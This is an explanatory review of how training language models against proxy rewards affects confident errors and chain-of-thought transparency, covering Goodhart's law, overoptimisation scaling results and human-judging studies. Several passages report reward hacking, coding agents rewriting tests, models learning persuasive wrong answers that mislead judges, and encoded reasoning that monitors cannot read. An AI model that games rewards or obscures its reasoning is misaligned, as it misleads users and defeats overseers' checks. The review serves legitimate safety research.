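# How Optimising Language Models Against Proxy Objectives Affects Their Errors and the Transparency of Their Reasoning

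## What are proxy objectives, confident errors and opaque reasoning?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers build the model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting model is good at continuing text and little else. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the second stage, shows how the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the second stage, writes two sentences about Bush and stops.

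Lambert divides that later stage, called post-training, into three parts. In instruction fine-tuning, the model learns from example questions and answers. Preference fine-tuning moves it toward answers that people like better. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that a program can check. Reinforcement learning means letting the model produce outputs, scoring them, and adjusting its parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. For DeepSeek R1, the model that made RLVR popular in early 2025, post-training took about 147,000 GPU-hours, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining. Developers have spent a growing share of compute on post-training since then.

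Models trained heavily with RLVR usually write a chain of thought, the intermediate text before the final answer, which can run to thousands of tokens. Earlier chat models wrote something similar if a user asked them to think step by step, but that text had to be as helpful and harmless as any other reply. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), training for reasoning models rewards the answer and doesn't penalise the chain of thought, so in effect it searches for whatever chains are most useful for reaching a high-reward answer.

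### The score that stands in for the goal

Developers can't directly measure what they want from a model, such as help that is correct, honest and clear, so they train it on a proxy objective, a measurable score that stands in for what they want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap as the difference between the true objective and the proxy for a given prompt and output. Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, is a warning about this gap.

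One common proxy is the score of a reward model, a model trained to predict which outputs people prefer or which solutions are correct. In the preference version, annotators pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to score responses so that the difference between two scores predicts the choice. In the simplest form, the probability that people prefer response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^−(A's score − B's score)), so a two-point lead means a probability of about 88%. For example, if the prompt asks for the sum of 3/4 and 1/6, a tidy worked solution ending in 11/12 might score 2.1, while 11/12 alone might score 0.3.

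The other is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. In Lambert's example, the task is to find the sum of all primes below 20. A program extracts the final number from the response, compares it with the correct answer, 77, and returns 1 if they match. A response that listed the wrong primes but reached 77 by luck would also earn 1. RLVR is training on outcome rewards that can be checked in this way, using unit tests instead of an answer key when the task is to write code.

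Lambert says most RLVR set-ups do without a reward model because models are robust to over-optimisation on mathematics and code. Wang and colleagues say the outcome reward still leaves room for guessing and made-up reasoning, since the checker does not examine the steps. These positions are largely compatible, because a program that compares numbers is unlikely to accept a wrong number but has no information about anything else.

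### One step of GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, is a common RLVR algorithm. It scores each sampled answer against the other answers sampled for the same question. For example, the model might attempt one problem eight times, and the checker might mark two attempts 1 and six attempts 0.

The mean mark is 2/8, or 0.25. Subtracting it leaves 0.75 for each right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. The algorithm then divides these values by the standard deviation of the marks, which is √(k(G − k))/G for k right answers out of G, or √12/8 (about 0.43) here. The results, called advantages, are roughly 1.73 for a right answer and −0.58 for a wrong one. The step adjusts the network's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Every token in an answer gets that answer's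 advantage.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that when answers are marked 0 or 1, the update equals the group's standard deviation multiplied by a contrast between the right and wrong answers. A problem therefore contributes most to the update when half the answers are right, and nothing when all are right or all are wrong, because the standard deviation is then zero. They estimate that 44% of groups of eight contribute nothing on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates. If only one of the eight answers is right, it gets an advantage of about 2.65. Some developers leave out the division by the standard deviation because it shifts weight toward very hard and very easy problems.

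Under this arithmetic, when a solution happens to reach the correct answer, any faulty line in it becomes more likely along with the sound ones. A hedged wrong answer also scores exactly the same as a confident wrong answer, and "I don't know" usually scores 0 as well.

### Counting optimisation pressure

Optimisation pressure is how far training or selection has moved a model's outputs toward high proxy scores. Its crudest measure in training is the number of steps. Best-of-n sampling applies pressure without training. The developer draws n answers, keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and uses n as the measure of pressure.

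A more general measure of optimisation pressure is KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's distribution of outputs has moved from the starting model's. It is the average, over outputs sampled from the trained model, of the logarithm of each output's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the starting model. If the starting model gave a certain answer one time in eight and the trained model always gives it, the divergence is log 8, or about 2.1 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For best-of-n, the formula is log n − (n − 1)/n. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used it in early and influential measurements of overoptimisation. The divergence grows slowly with the number of samples, from about 1.8 nats for sixteen samples to about 6 for a thousand and about 10 for sixty thousand.

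*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) treats the divergence as a limit on training, which seeks the highest expected proxy reward available within K nats of the starting model. Divergence works well for comparing runs of one method but is misleading across methods, because 10 nats from reinforcement learning and 10 nats from best-of-n do not reflect equal optimisation pressure. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation. They also point out that a model can drift in ways unrelated to reward, which raises the divergence without changing the proxy or true score.

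### Confident errors

A confident error is a wrong answer that a model gives with high stated or measured confidence, or gives when it should have declined to answer. The phrase covers several failures that need different tests.

The plainest kind of confident error is high confidence in a wrong answer, as when a model is 95% confident that 3/4 and 1/6 add up to 13/12. A different error is to answer when the model should have abstained, or declined to answer. For example, it should abstain when asked "A train leaves at three o'clock at 60 km/h; when does it arrive?", because the distance is missing. A model can make this error even when it is quite unsure of its answer. If a right answer scores one, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, which is better than abstaining. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note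 in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that most benchmarks score answers this way.

A wrong solution can also persuade its reader. Whether it does depends on the text and the reader, and may not depend on the model's own confidence. For example, a tired marker can accept a fluent proof that divides by zero, whatever probability the model gave it. A proxy can miss the error too. Wang and colleagues observe that a flawed evaluator may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score.

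Measuring confident errors requires a number for the model's confidence, which researchers get in three ways. The first uses token probabilities, multiplying the probabilities the model gave to each token of its answer. The product shrinks with length (a hundred tokens at 99% each multiply to 37%), so many studies correct for length. The second uses stated confidence, where researchers ask the model how sure it is and it gives a reply such as "I am 80% sure". The third uses agreement between samples, where researchers sample several answers to the same question and count seven matching answers out of ten as 70% confidence.

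The three readings are not interchangeable. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can have sound token probabilities and unsound stated confidence, or the reverse, and that users see only the text. Researchers have not settled which reading is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier studies, some favouring stated confidence, some token probabilities and some agreement, and shows that the ranking can change with how the comparison is measured, even for the same answers. A claim that training made a model "more confident" is incomplete unless it specifies which reading was used.

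Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Among answers given at 70%, about 70% should be correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error. An analyst sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

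*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also reports positive calibration error, which is the same sum restricted to bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, so it counts only overconfidence.

If a model is 90% confident in ten of its twenty answers and gets 6 of them right, it is overconfident by 0.30 on those ten. They are half of all the answers, so they add 0.15 to the expected calibration error. If it is 60% confident in the other ten and gets 7 right, it is underconfident by 0.10, which adds 0.05. The expected calibration error is therefore 0.20, while the positive calibration error, which counts only overconfidence, is 0.15.

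Both figures depend on where the analyst sets the bin boundaries. A model could also bring either error to zero in the example by attaching 65%, its overall accuracy, to all twenty answers, which would not help a user decide which ones to check. Ma and colleagues adopted the overconfidence-only version partly because rising accuracy can by itself lower the ordinary one during training, though it also narrows the gap in an overconfident bin. A well-calibrated model can still make many confident errors. If it gives a thousand answers at 90% confidence and nine hundred are right, its expected calibration error is zero, but the other hundred are confident errors.

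For these reasons, studies often add other measures. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so it depends only on how the confidence values rank. In the twenty-answer example, AUROC is about 0.45 with ties counted as half. This is slightly worse than the 0.5 expected by chance, because the model was right more often at 60% confidence than at 90%.

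### Opaque reasoning

A chain of thought can also be hard to follow or leave out steps the reader needs. Legibility is how easily a person or a weaker model can follow a written solution and spot its errors, and the legibility tax is the accuracy lost by keeping solutions easy to check. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower measure of legibility. A language model grades the text from 0 (gibberish, or the wrong language) to 4 (easy to follow throughout), deliberately ignoring whether the reasoning is any good. It separately grades coverage, which is whether the text contains all the steps a reader would need to reach the answer.

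A chain of thought may also be readable but have no effect on the answer. The causal importance of reasoning is how much the final answer depends on the chain of thought written before it. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) call a chain load-bearing if the model needs it to reach its answer, and test this by comparing the probability of the answer with and without the chain. If the probability barely changes, the reasoning is post-hoc, meaning the model had its answer before the explanation or early in it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) runs a related test by cutting the chain short.

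The third problem is text that does not reveal what the model is doing. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a coding test, from what it writes or does. OpenAI stresses that monitorability depends on the observer as much as on the model. A common score multiplies the share of misbehaviour the observer catches by the share of innocent cases it clears, so a monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. Many authors instead use the term faithfulness, which refers to whether the text matches the computation that produced the answer. Emmons and colleagues prefer monitorability because nobody can yet read that computation well enough to measure the match directly.

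Any of these failures can occur without the others. Liu and colleagues trained one model to write its reasoning in a fixed code, with substitutes for numerals and key terms. They call this text load-bearing because removing it hurts performance, but a monitor without the codebook cannot understand it. They trained another model on prompts that already contained the answer, so its reasoning could look ordinary and contribute nothing. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports a commercial case from late 2026, in which Google DeepMind found its Gemini 4 Argon model harder to monitor than earlier models, although its chain of thought was still legible.

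## Why would pushing harder on a measure hurt what it stands for?

Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, in which the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Both versions leave open why the relationship collapses, and whether pushing on the measure harms the goal or merely stops improving it.

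### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the proxy and affects every inexact measure. If a proxy equals the goal plus random error, selecting the highest scores favours errors that raise the score as well as real quality. A reward model trained on a limited number of human comparisons will score some answers too high by accident, and a developer who keeps the top-scoring answer out of many will tend to keep one of those.

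In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model learns that length is good, and the policy (the model under training) writes answers far longer than any in that data, where extra length no longer helps. They had seen this happen in other experiments. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. Someone who knows how noisy a proxy is can discount its scores, but a sharp change outside the observed range is harder to anticipate.

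Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy and a goal are correlated, but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, but padding an uninformative answer makes it longer without making it better. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a case from prompt optimisation, the automatic rewriting of a model's instructions. One rewrite raised a score for "rationale alignment" from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating vocabulary, while the model's precision at identifying defects did not improve.

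Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. In the standard story, a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. In language-model training, the agent can be the model itself. For instance, a coding agent may rewrite the tests it is supposed to pass, which Wang and colleagues list as a known kind of reward hacking. Tampering with a test is also a causal failure, so the categories overlap here. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to use adversarial strategies, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones.

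### The best of 100 samples

The effect of regressional Goodhart alone is easy to calculate. Suppose the quality of a model's responses is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy score is quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. A developer samples 100 responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

The variances of quality and error add up to 2, so the proxy's standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 standard normal draws is about 2.51 on average. The winner's expected proxy score is therefore 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. For the share of this that is real, Gao and colleagues prove a formula that, with both averages at zero, reduces to

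expected quality = proxy score × Var(quality) ÷ (Var(quality) + Var(error))

The two variances are equal here, so the winner's expected quality is half its score, about 1.8, and the rest of the score is error in the proxy. Selecting with a perfect proxy would have given a response of quality 2.5.

Comparing more samples still raises the winner's expected quality, from 1.1 with ten samples to 2.7 with ten thousand. Each additional sample adds less, but the expected quality never falls. The gap between score and quality also widens from 1.1 to 2.7, so a developer who takes the scores at face value becomes increasingly overoptimistic.

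The proxy does get worse at ranking the best responses. Its correlation with quality is 0.71 across all responses but only about 0.30 among the top 1%. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that when quality and error are normal and independent, this correlation falls to zero as the top fraction shrinks, though extremely slowly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this pattern benign because quality keeps rising even as its correlation with the proxy disappears. The paper shows that the pattern still holds when quality and error are somewhat correlated, provided they are jointly normal and quality varies more than error.

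### Errors with heavy tails

The benign result depends on large errors being very rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. For example, the error might exceed 10 points for one response in a hundred, 100 points for one in ten thousand and 1,000 points for one in a million. Quality that follows a standard normal distribution exceeds 5 points only about once in 3.5 million responses. Quality still has some influence on which response scores highest among a handful of samples, but among a million, the top score is almost certainly due to an enormous error, and the winner's expected quality falls back close to that of a response picked at random.

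Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. They assume that error and quality are independent, that quality has a finite mean, and that error has a heavy tail, sufficiently heavier than that of quality. As the required proxy score rises, the expected quality of the responses that meet it returns to the average for all responses. If the error's tail is instead thinner than any exponential, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit.

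El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where pushing the proxy further is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm. Most of their theorems also assume that error is independent of quality. When quality is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, average quality rises to a plateau as selection on the proxy gets stronger, which is the weak case. When the error follows a power law (a common kind of heavy tail), average quality rises and then falls back towards 0.5, its value without any selection. This happens because, under a power law, errors that pass a higher threshold tend to pass it by more. A poor response needs a larger error than a good one to reach the same proxy score, so the poor responses that reach it tend to end up with higher scores. Among the top-scoring responses, the correlation between proxy and quality can therefore be as low as about −0.5.

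For such errors they suggest a rough limit on selection. If the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9, a developer should keep at least about the top half of candidates. Safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures assume that the goal has an upper bound. If quality also has a power-law tail, the harm may begin only when selection is much stronger, and if that tail is thicker than the error's, the proxy remains excellent.

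Developers commonly try to limit reward errors by penalising KL divergence from the starting model. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed. In the example above, responses with errors over 1,000 points make up a millionth of the output. Raising their share to one in a hundred increases the average proxy score by at least about ten points but adds only about 0.08 nats of divergence. If scores were normally distributed, that much divergence could raise the average by at most 0.4 of a standard deviation. This result does not require independence, but it proves only that policies with high proxy scores and low divergence exist. Whether training finds them depends on the training dynamics, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow.

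They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal, as were a smaller model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens did not clearly show whether the tail was heavy. A search for adversarial inputs found text that Starling scored at 2.24, against an average of 0.33. But the text was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of over 13 nats and raise the average score by about 0.02. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, although the tests measured rewards and could not isolate the errors.

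### Large errors on bad answers

Light tails are not enough if the errors depend on quality. Suppose a reward model scores 999 of every 1,000 responses at exactly their true quality, which is standard normal as before. The remaining response contains an invented citation, which gives it a true quality of −2, but the reward model scores it 6. Over all responses, the correlation between proxy and quality is 0.97, compared with 0.71 for the noisy proxy. The table compares the two proxies.

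| Samples compared | Noisy proxy: winner's score | Noisy proxy: winner's quality | Invented citations: winner's quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | −2.0 |

The more accurate proxy does better than the other at 100 samples but very badly at 10,000, because the candidates then almost certainly include an invented citation that outscores all the honest ones. A developer who checked the reward model on 100 ordinary responses would miss the problem about nine times in ten. Quality falls because the proxy gives the worst responses its highest scores, not because its errors are heavy-tailed, since the largest error is only 8 points.

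El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that optimising a proxy can lower quality without limit when the proxy's error depends on quality. In their example, the error has zero mean and the same variance at every level of quality, but its tail is heaviest among the worst outputs. Pushing the proxy up then drives expected quality towards minus infinity. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which a power-law error tends to be larger when quality is low, and pushing the proxy up drives quality to its minimum. Oddly, quality falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. Both cases show only what is possible, and neither paper fits its case to a real reward model.

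### The gold reward model experiment

To find out which case real reward models resemble, researchers need to know the true quality of many outputs, and human judgements are too expensive to collect on that scale. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced human judges with a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred, and trained smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's scores for the outputs.

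As the pressure increased, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Two formulas fit the gold score, with d as the square root of the KL divergence (log n − (n − 1)/n for best-of-n) and α and β as constants for each proxy:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the scores well up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement-learning curve has an infinite slope at zero, so it probably fails for very small divergences.

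Setting the slope to zero shows that the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β. It returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. If it peaked at 4 nats (about 150 samples), the gain would be gone at 16 nats (about 24 million samples). The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

Larger reward models withstood more optimisation. In reinforcement learning, α stayed roughly constant across sizes while β shrank, so the gold score peaked higher and at a greater divergence. With α at 1, for example, cutting β from a half to a third would move the peak from about 7 nats to about 55 and raise the score there from 1.4 to 2.5. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from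 optimisation because it started out better, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence, though this may depend on the training settings.

If noise were the only cause, the formula from the best-of-100 example implies that gold scores would keep rising with the proxy, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. Kwa and colleagues infer from the light tails they measured that errors in these reward models probably depend on quality, which is compatible with that explanation. They don't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

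The gold model is also a proxy for people's judgments. One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The answer chosen from ten samples was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. The answer chosen from 100 samples was about a tornado and scored −0.34. The answer chosen from 30,000 was about potholes and scored 0.55, higher than the sponge. Scores on single questions are noisy, but the experiment only measures divergence between two reward models, so it can't detect errors that the gold model shares with its proxies or makes on its own.

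### What later work confirmed and revised

The same curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so padding explains at most part of it.

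Aouad and colleagues explain why the square root of the divergence appears in these curves. They prove that if true quality is normally distributed, no policy within K nats of the starting model can gain more than √(2K) standard deviations. Best-of-100 has a divergence of 3.6 nats, which allows a gain of up to 2.7 standard deviations, and selection with a perfect proxy achieves 2.5. Gao and colleagues had looked without success for a rule for the amount of preference data, and Aouad and colleagues provide one. In their model, the best achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so squaring that number raises the gain by only about 40%. The divergence a developer can safely allow grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

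Their experiment repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the rule explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for a plain logarithm and 57% for a straight line. The square root was statistically preferable to the logarithm only for the two larger proxies. The rule also held when label noise flipped about a third of the preferences. However, Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model rather than training a policy, so the rule remains untested in reinforcement learning.

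Other work suggests that optimising against an imperfect proxy does not always make true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) of selection at the time of use, which finds four possible patterns for true reward: steady improvement, a rise and fall, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. A proxy that overstates every response by the same amount, however large, is harmless because it still ranks the responses correctly.

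Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that strong Goodhart is the plausible default for general-purpose AI, because developers cannot characterise the gap between proxy and intent. They also argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Their argument for the default seems too quick, since not knowing how errors relate to quality is a good reason for caution but doesn't show that the relationship is harmful. Their claim about the breaking point is better supported. Gao and colleagues could forecast their curves only because they had a gold score to fit them to. During ordinary training, developers see only the proxy score, which keeps rising after the gold score peaks.

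### Mismeasured and unmeasured qualities

In all of these results, quality is a single number. But an answer has separate qualities, such as confidence and readability, and the effect of optimisation on each depends on whether the proxy measures it badly or leaves it out.

Wang and colleagues note that an authoritative tone reliably wins annotators' approval. A reward model trained on human preferences may therefore give an answer a higher score for sounding sure, whether or not it is right. Because this error is part of the score, optimisation selects for it directly. The theory predicts that answers will sound surer than their accuracy warrants, and that this gap will grow with more optimisation.

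An outcome reward doesn't measure confidence or readability, because the checker looks only at the final answer. Even a perfect checker wouldn't control how the answer reads or how sure the model is. It would only keep correctness from showing the rise and fall seen in the gold-model experiment.

An unmeasured quality can still change if it is correlated with the score. In the best-of-100 setting, if everything is normally distributed, the quality shifts by 2.5 standard deviations times that correlation. If readability has a correlation of 0.2 with the score, the selected solution is half a standard deviation more readable than average. A correlation of −0.2 makes it less readable by the same amount, and a correlation of zero has no effect. Competition for resources can also reduce an unmeasured quality. Gao and colleagues point to a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which a proxy that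 omits some features of the goal can, under certain conditions, cause unlimited loss. In a chain of thought, the scarce resource might be length, since tokens spent explaining one step to a reader are not available for checking another.

These shifts are harder to predict under reinforcement learning than under selection, because the policy changes during training and may start producing kinds of text that were rare or absent in the starting model's samples. A correlation measured before training may not hold later. The theory therefore does not establish in general whether outcome rewards make a model more or less confident in its wrong answers, or make its reasoning easier or harder to read.

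## Does optimising for a judge's approval produce wrong answers that look right?

When the proxy is a judge's approval, a wrong answer can earn a high score by looking right. The judge may be a verifier (a reward model that predicts whether a solution is correct), a reward model trained on people's preferences, or a person. Experiments with all three have found such errors, but the evidence is uneven, and other researchers have challenged one of the best-known results.

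### Searching through more solutions

An early case comes from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of simple arithmetic. The researchers fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model to write solutions, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each one by whether its final answer was right. They then trained a verifier of the same size to predict these labels. Some solutions reached the right answer through faulty reasoning but were still labelled correct.

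For each test problem, they sampled 100 new solutions and kept the one with the highest verifier score. With this method, the 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that gave one answer per problem. Accuracy kept rising as they increased the number of solutions to 400, then started to fall. The best-of-n formula puts that peak at a KL divergence of about 5 nats.

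Cobbe and colleagues suggest that past the peak, the risk of finding a solution that fools the verifier outweighs the benefit of searching. Suppose, for example, that a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average. Once in 5,000 attempts, it writes a wrong solution that the verifier scores above every right one. The verifier scores all other wrong solutions below the right ones. The chance of selecting a right solution is then highest when the verifier compares about 390 solutions.

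| Solutions compared | KL divergence (nats) | Chance that the pool has a right solution | Chance that it has one that fools the verifier | Chance that the verifier picks a right solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 63% | 2% | 62% |
| 400 | 5.0 | 98% | 8% | 91% |
| 3,200 | 7.1 | almost 100% | 47% | 53% |

A pool of 400 solutions almost always contains a correct one, so adding more helps little, but it keeps raising the chance that the pool includes a wrong solution the verifier mistakes for a correct one. As in the example of the invented citations, results get worse even though the judge is as good as before.

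A partial fix is to let several high-scoring solutions vote on the final answer. Cobbe and colleagues got the best results by letting the top three to five vote when they had 100 solutions, and about the top 30 when they had 3,200. Voting probably helps because a wrong solution that the verifier mistakenly scores highly seldom has the same answer as the other top solutions. They also found that a large model writing solutions with a small verifier did much better than the reverse, which they took as a sign that verifiers often rely on fairly coarse heuristics.

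Gold scores also rose and then fell in Aouad and colleagues' 2026 experiment, so the pattern is not limited to models from 2021. But the experiment measured preference scores, so it does not show how many solutions to mathematics problems a developer could safely compare with a current verifier.

### A good selector that failed as a reward

In a Stanford course project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers into an equation that reaches a target. They then fitted a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations at the end of its reasoning to predict whether the answer will be right. The probe's AUROC was 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

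Using the probe to pick the best of 16 attempts raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. When Yeung and Ramaswamy then trained the model further with the probe's score as the reward, accuracy fell by 25 percentage points, or by 22 points when they started from an earlier version of the model. The model had exploited stylistic features that correlated with correctness in the probe's training data. Accuracy did not collapse when they multiplied the probe's score by the mark from an exact checker, so that a wrong answer could earn very little reward however highly the probe scored it.

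Best-of-16 can choose only among answers that the model already gives, whereas training can move the model towards new kinds of text that the probe misjudges. The reward experiment is student work on one very small model, and the pair did not repeat it on the larger model they also studied. Still, it suggests that a high AUROC on ordinary outputs is weak evidence that a score is safe to train on.

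### People judging against the clock

A verifier's mistakes matter less if people can spot them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether people can. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward imitates human judgements. They used two tasks:

- **Reading questions.** Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. One version trained against a reward model built from people's verdicts on such arguments. Another used a general reward model built from preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' replies.
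- **Programming.** DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote Python programs for problems that came with 34 tests on average. Its reward depended on passing only the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people checking programs typically wrote two or three simple tests of their own.

Wen and colleagues then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per question, and the students had ten minutes per program. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and both earned more for correct verdicts. The study covered 250 questions for each task.

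True accuracy barely increased after RLHF, but approval went up in every setting. The table also gives the share of wrong outputs that people accepted. Wen and colleagues computed this share only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Setting | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | Verdicts that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
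| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

In the first setting, people judging the trained model did worse than chance. Lack of effort does not seem to be the reason, since readers used the full three minutes for both versions of the model, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

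The judges' comments suggest what changed. Both versions of the reading model fabricated evidence, but the earlier version's evidence was sometimes nonsensical, and its argument could start by supporting one answer and end by supporting the other. The trained version argued consistently for one answer and supported it with plausible quotations and statistics. The trained programming model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges stopped trying to follow the code and relied on their own tests. One such program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the judge's first test.

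When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness as a control, accuracy improved and people's acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that flaws in the imitation of human judgement mislead people, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### How far the human study can be trusted

The time limit is one weakness. Most people need about a quarter of an hour to read 5,000 tokens, so readers given three minutes had to rely on the model's argument. They were wrong over 40% of the time even before RLHF. Wen and colleagues chose limits that earlier studies had used, and many real users are also in a hurry, but the results are weak evidence about careful reviewers.

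In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) raise a more serious objection, which concerns the training. They examined the code and concluded that major bugs had made the set-up unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. In their view, the reward models and the models in training lacked information they needed to learn the tasks. For example, the code cut short about 35% of the programming prompts. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code and could explain part of the loss of readability. When they corrected and reran one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims.

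The original researchers have replied that the flaws in the reward models are an intrinsic part of the design. This is partly fair, since real annotators also miss things and work with limited information. But a reward model that lacks the information to recognise a right answer is a worse judge than a person in a hurry, and persuasion becomes almost the only way to raise the score. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They doubt that this study shows how far standard training leads models to act on that incentive, and they describe their own counter-evidence as "not comprehensive".

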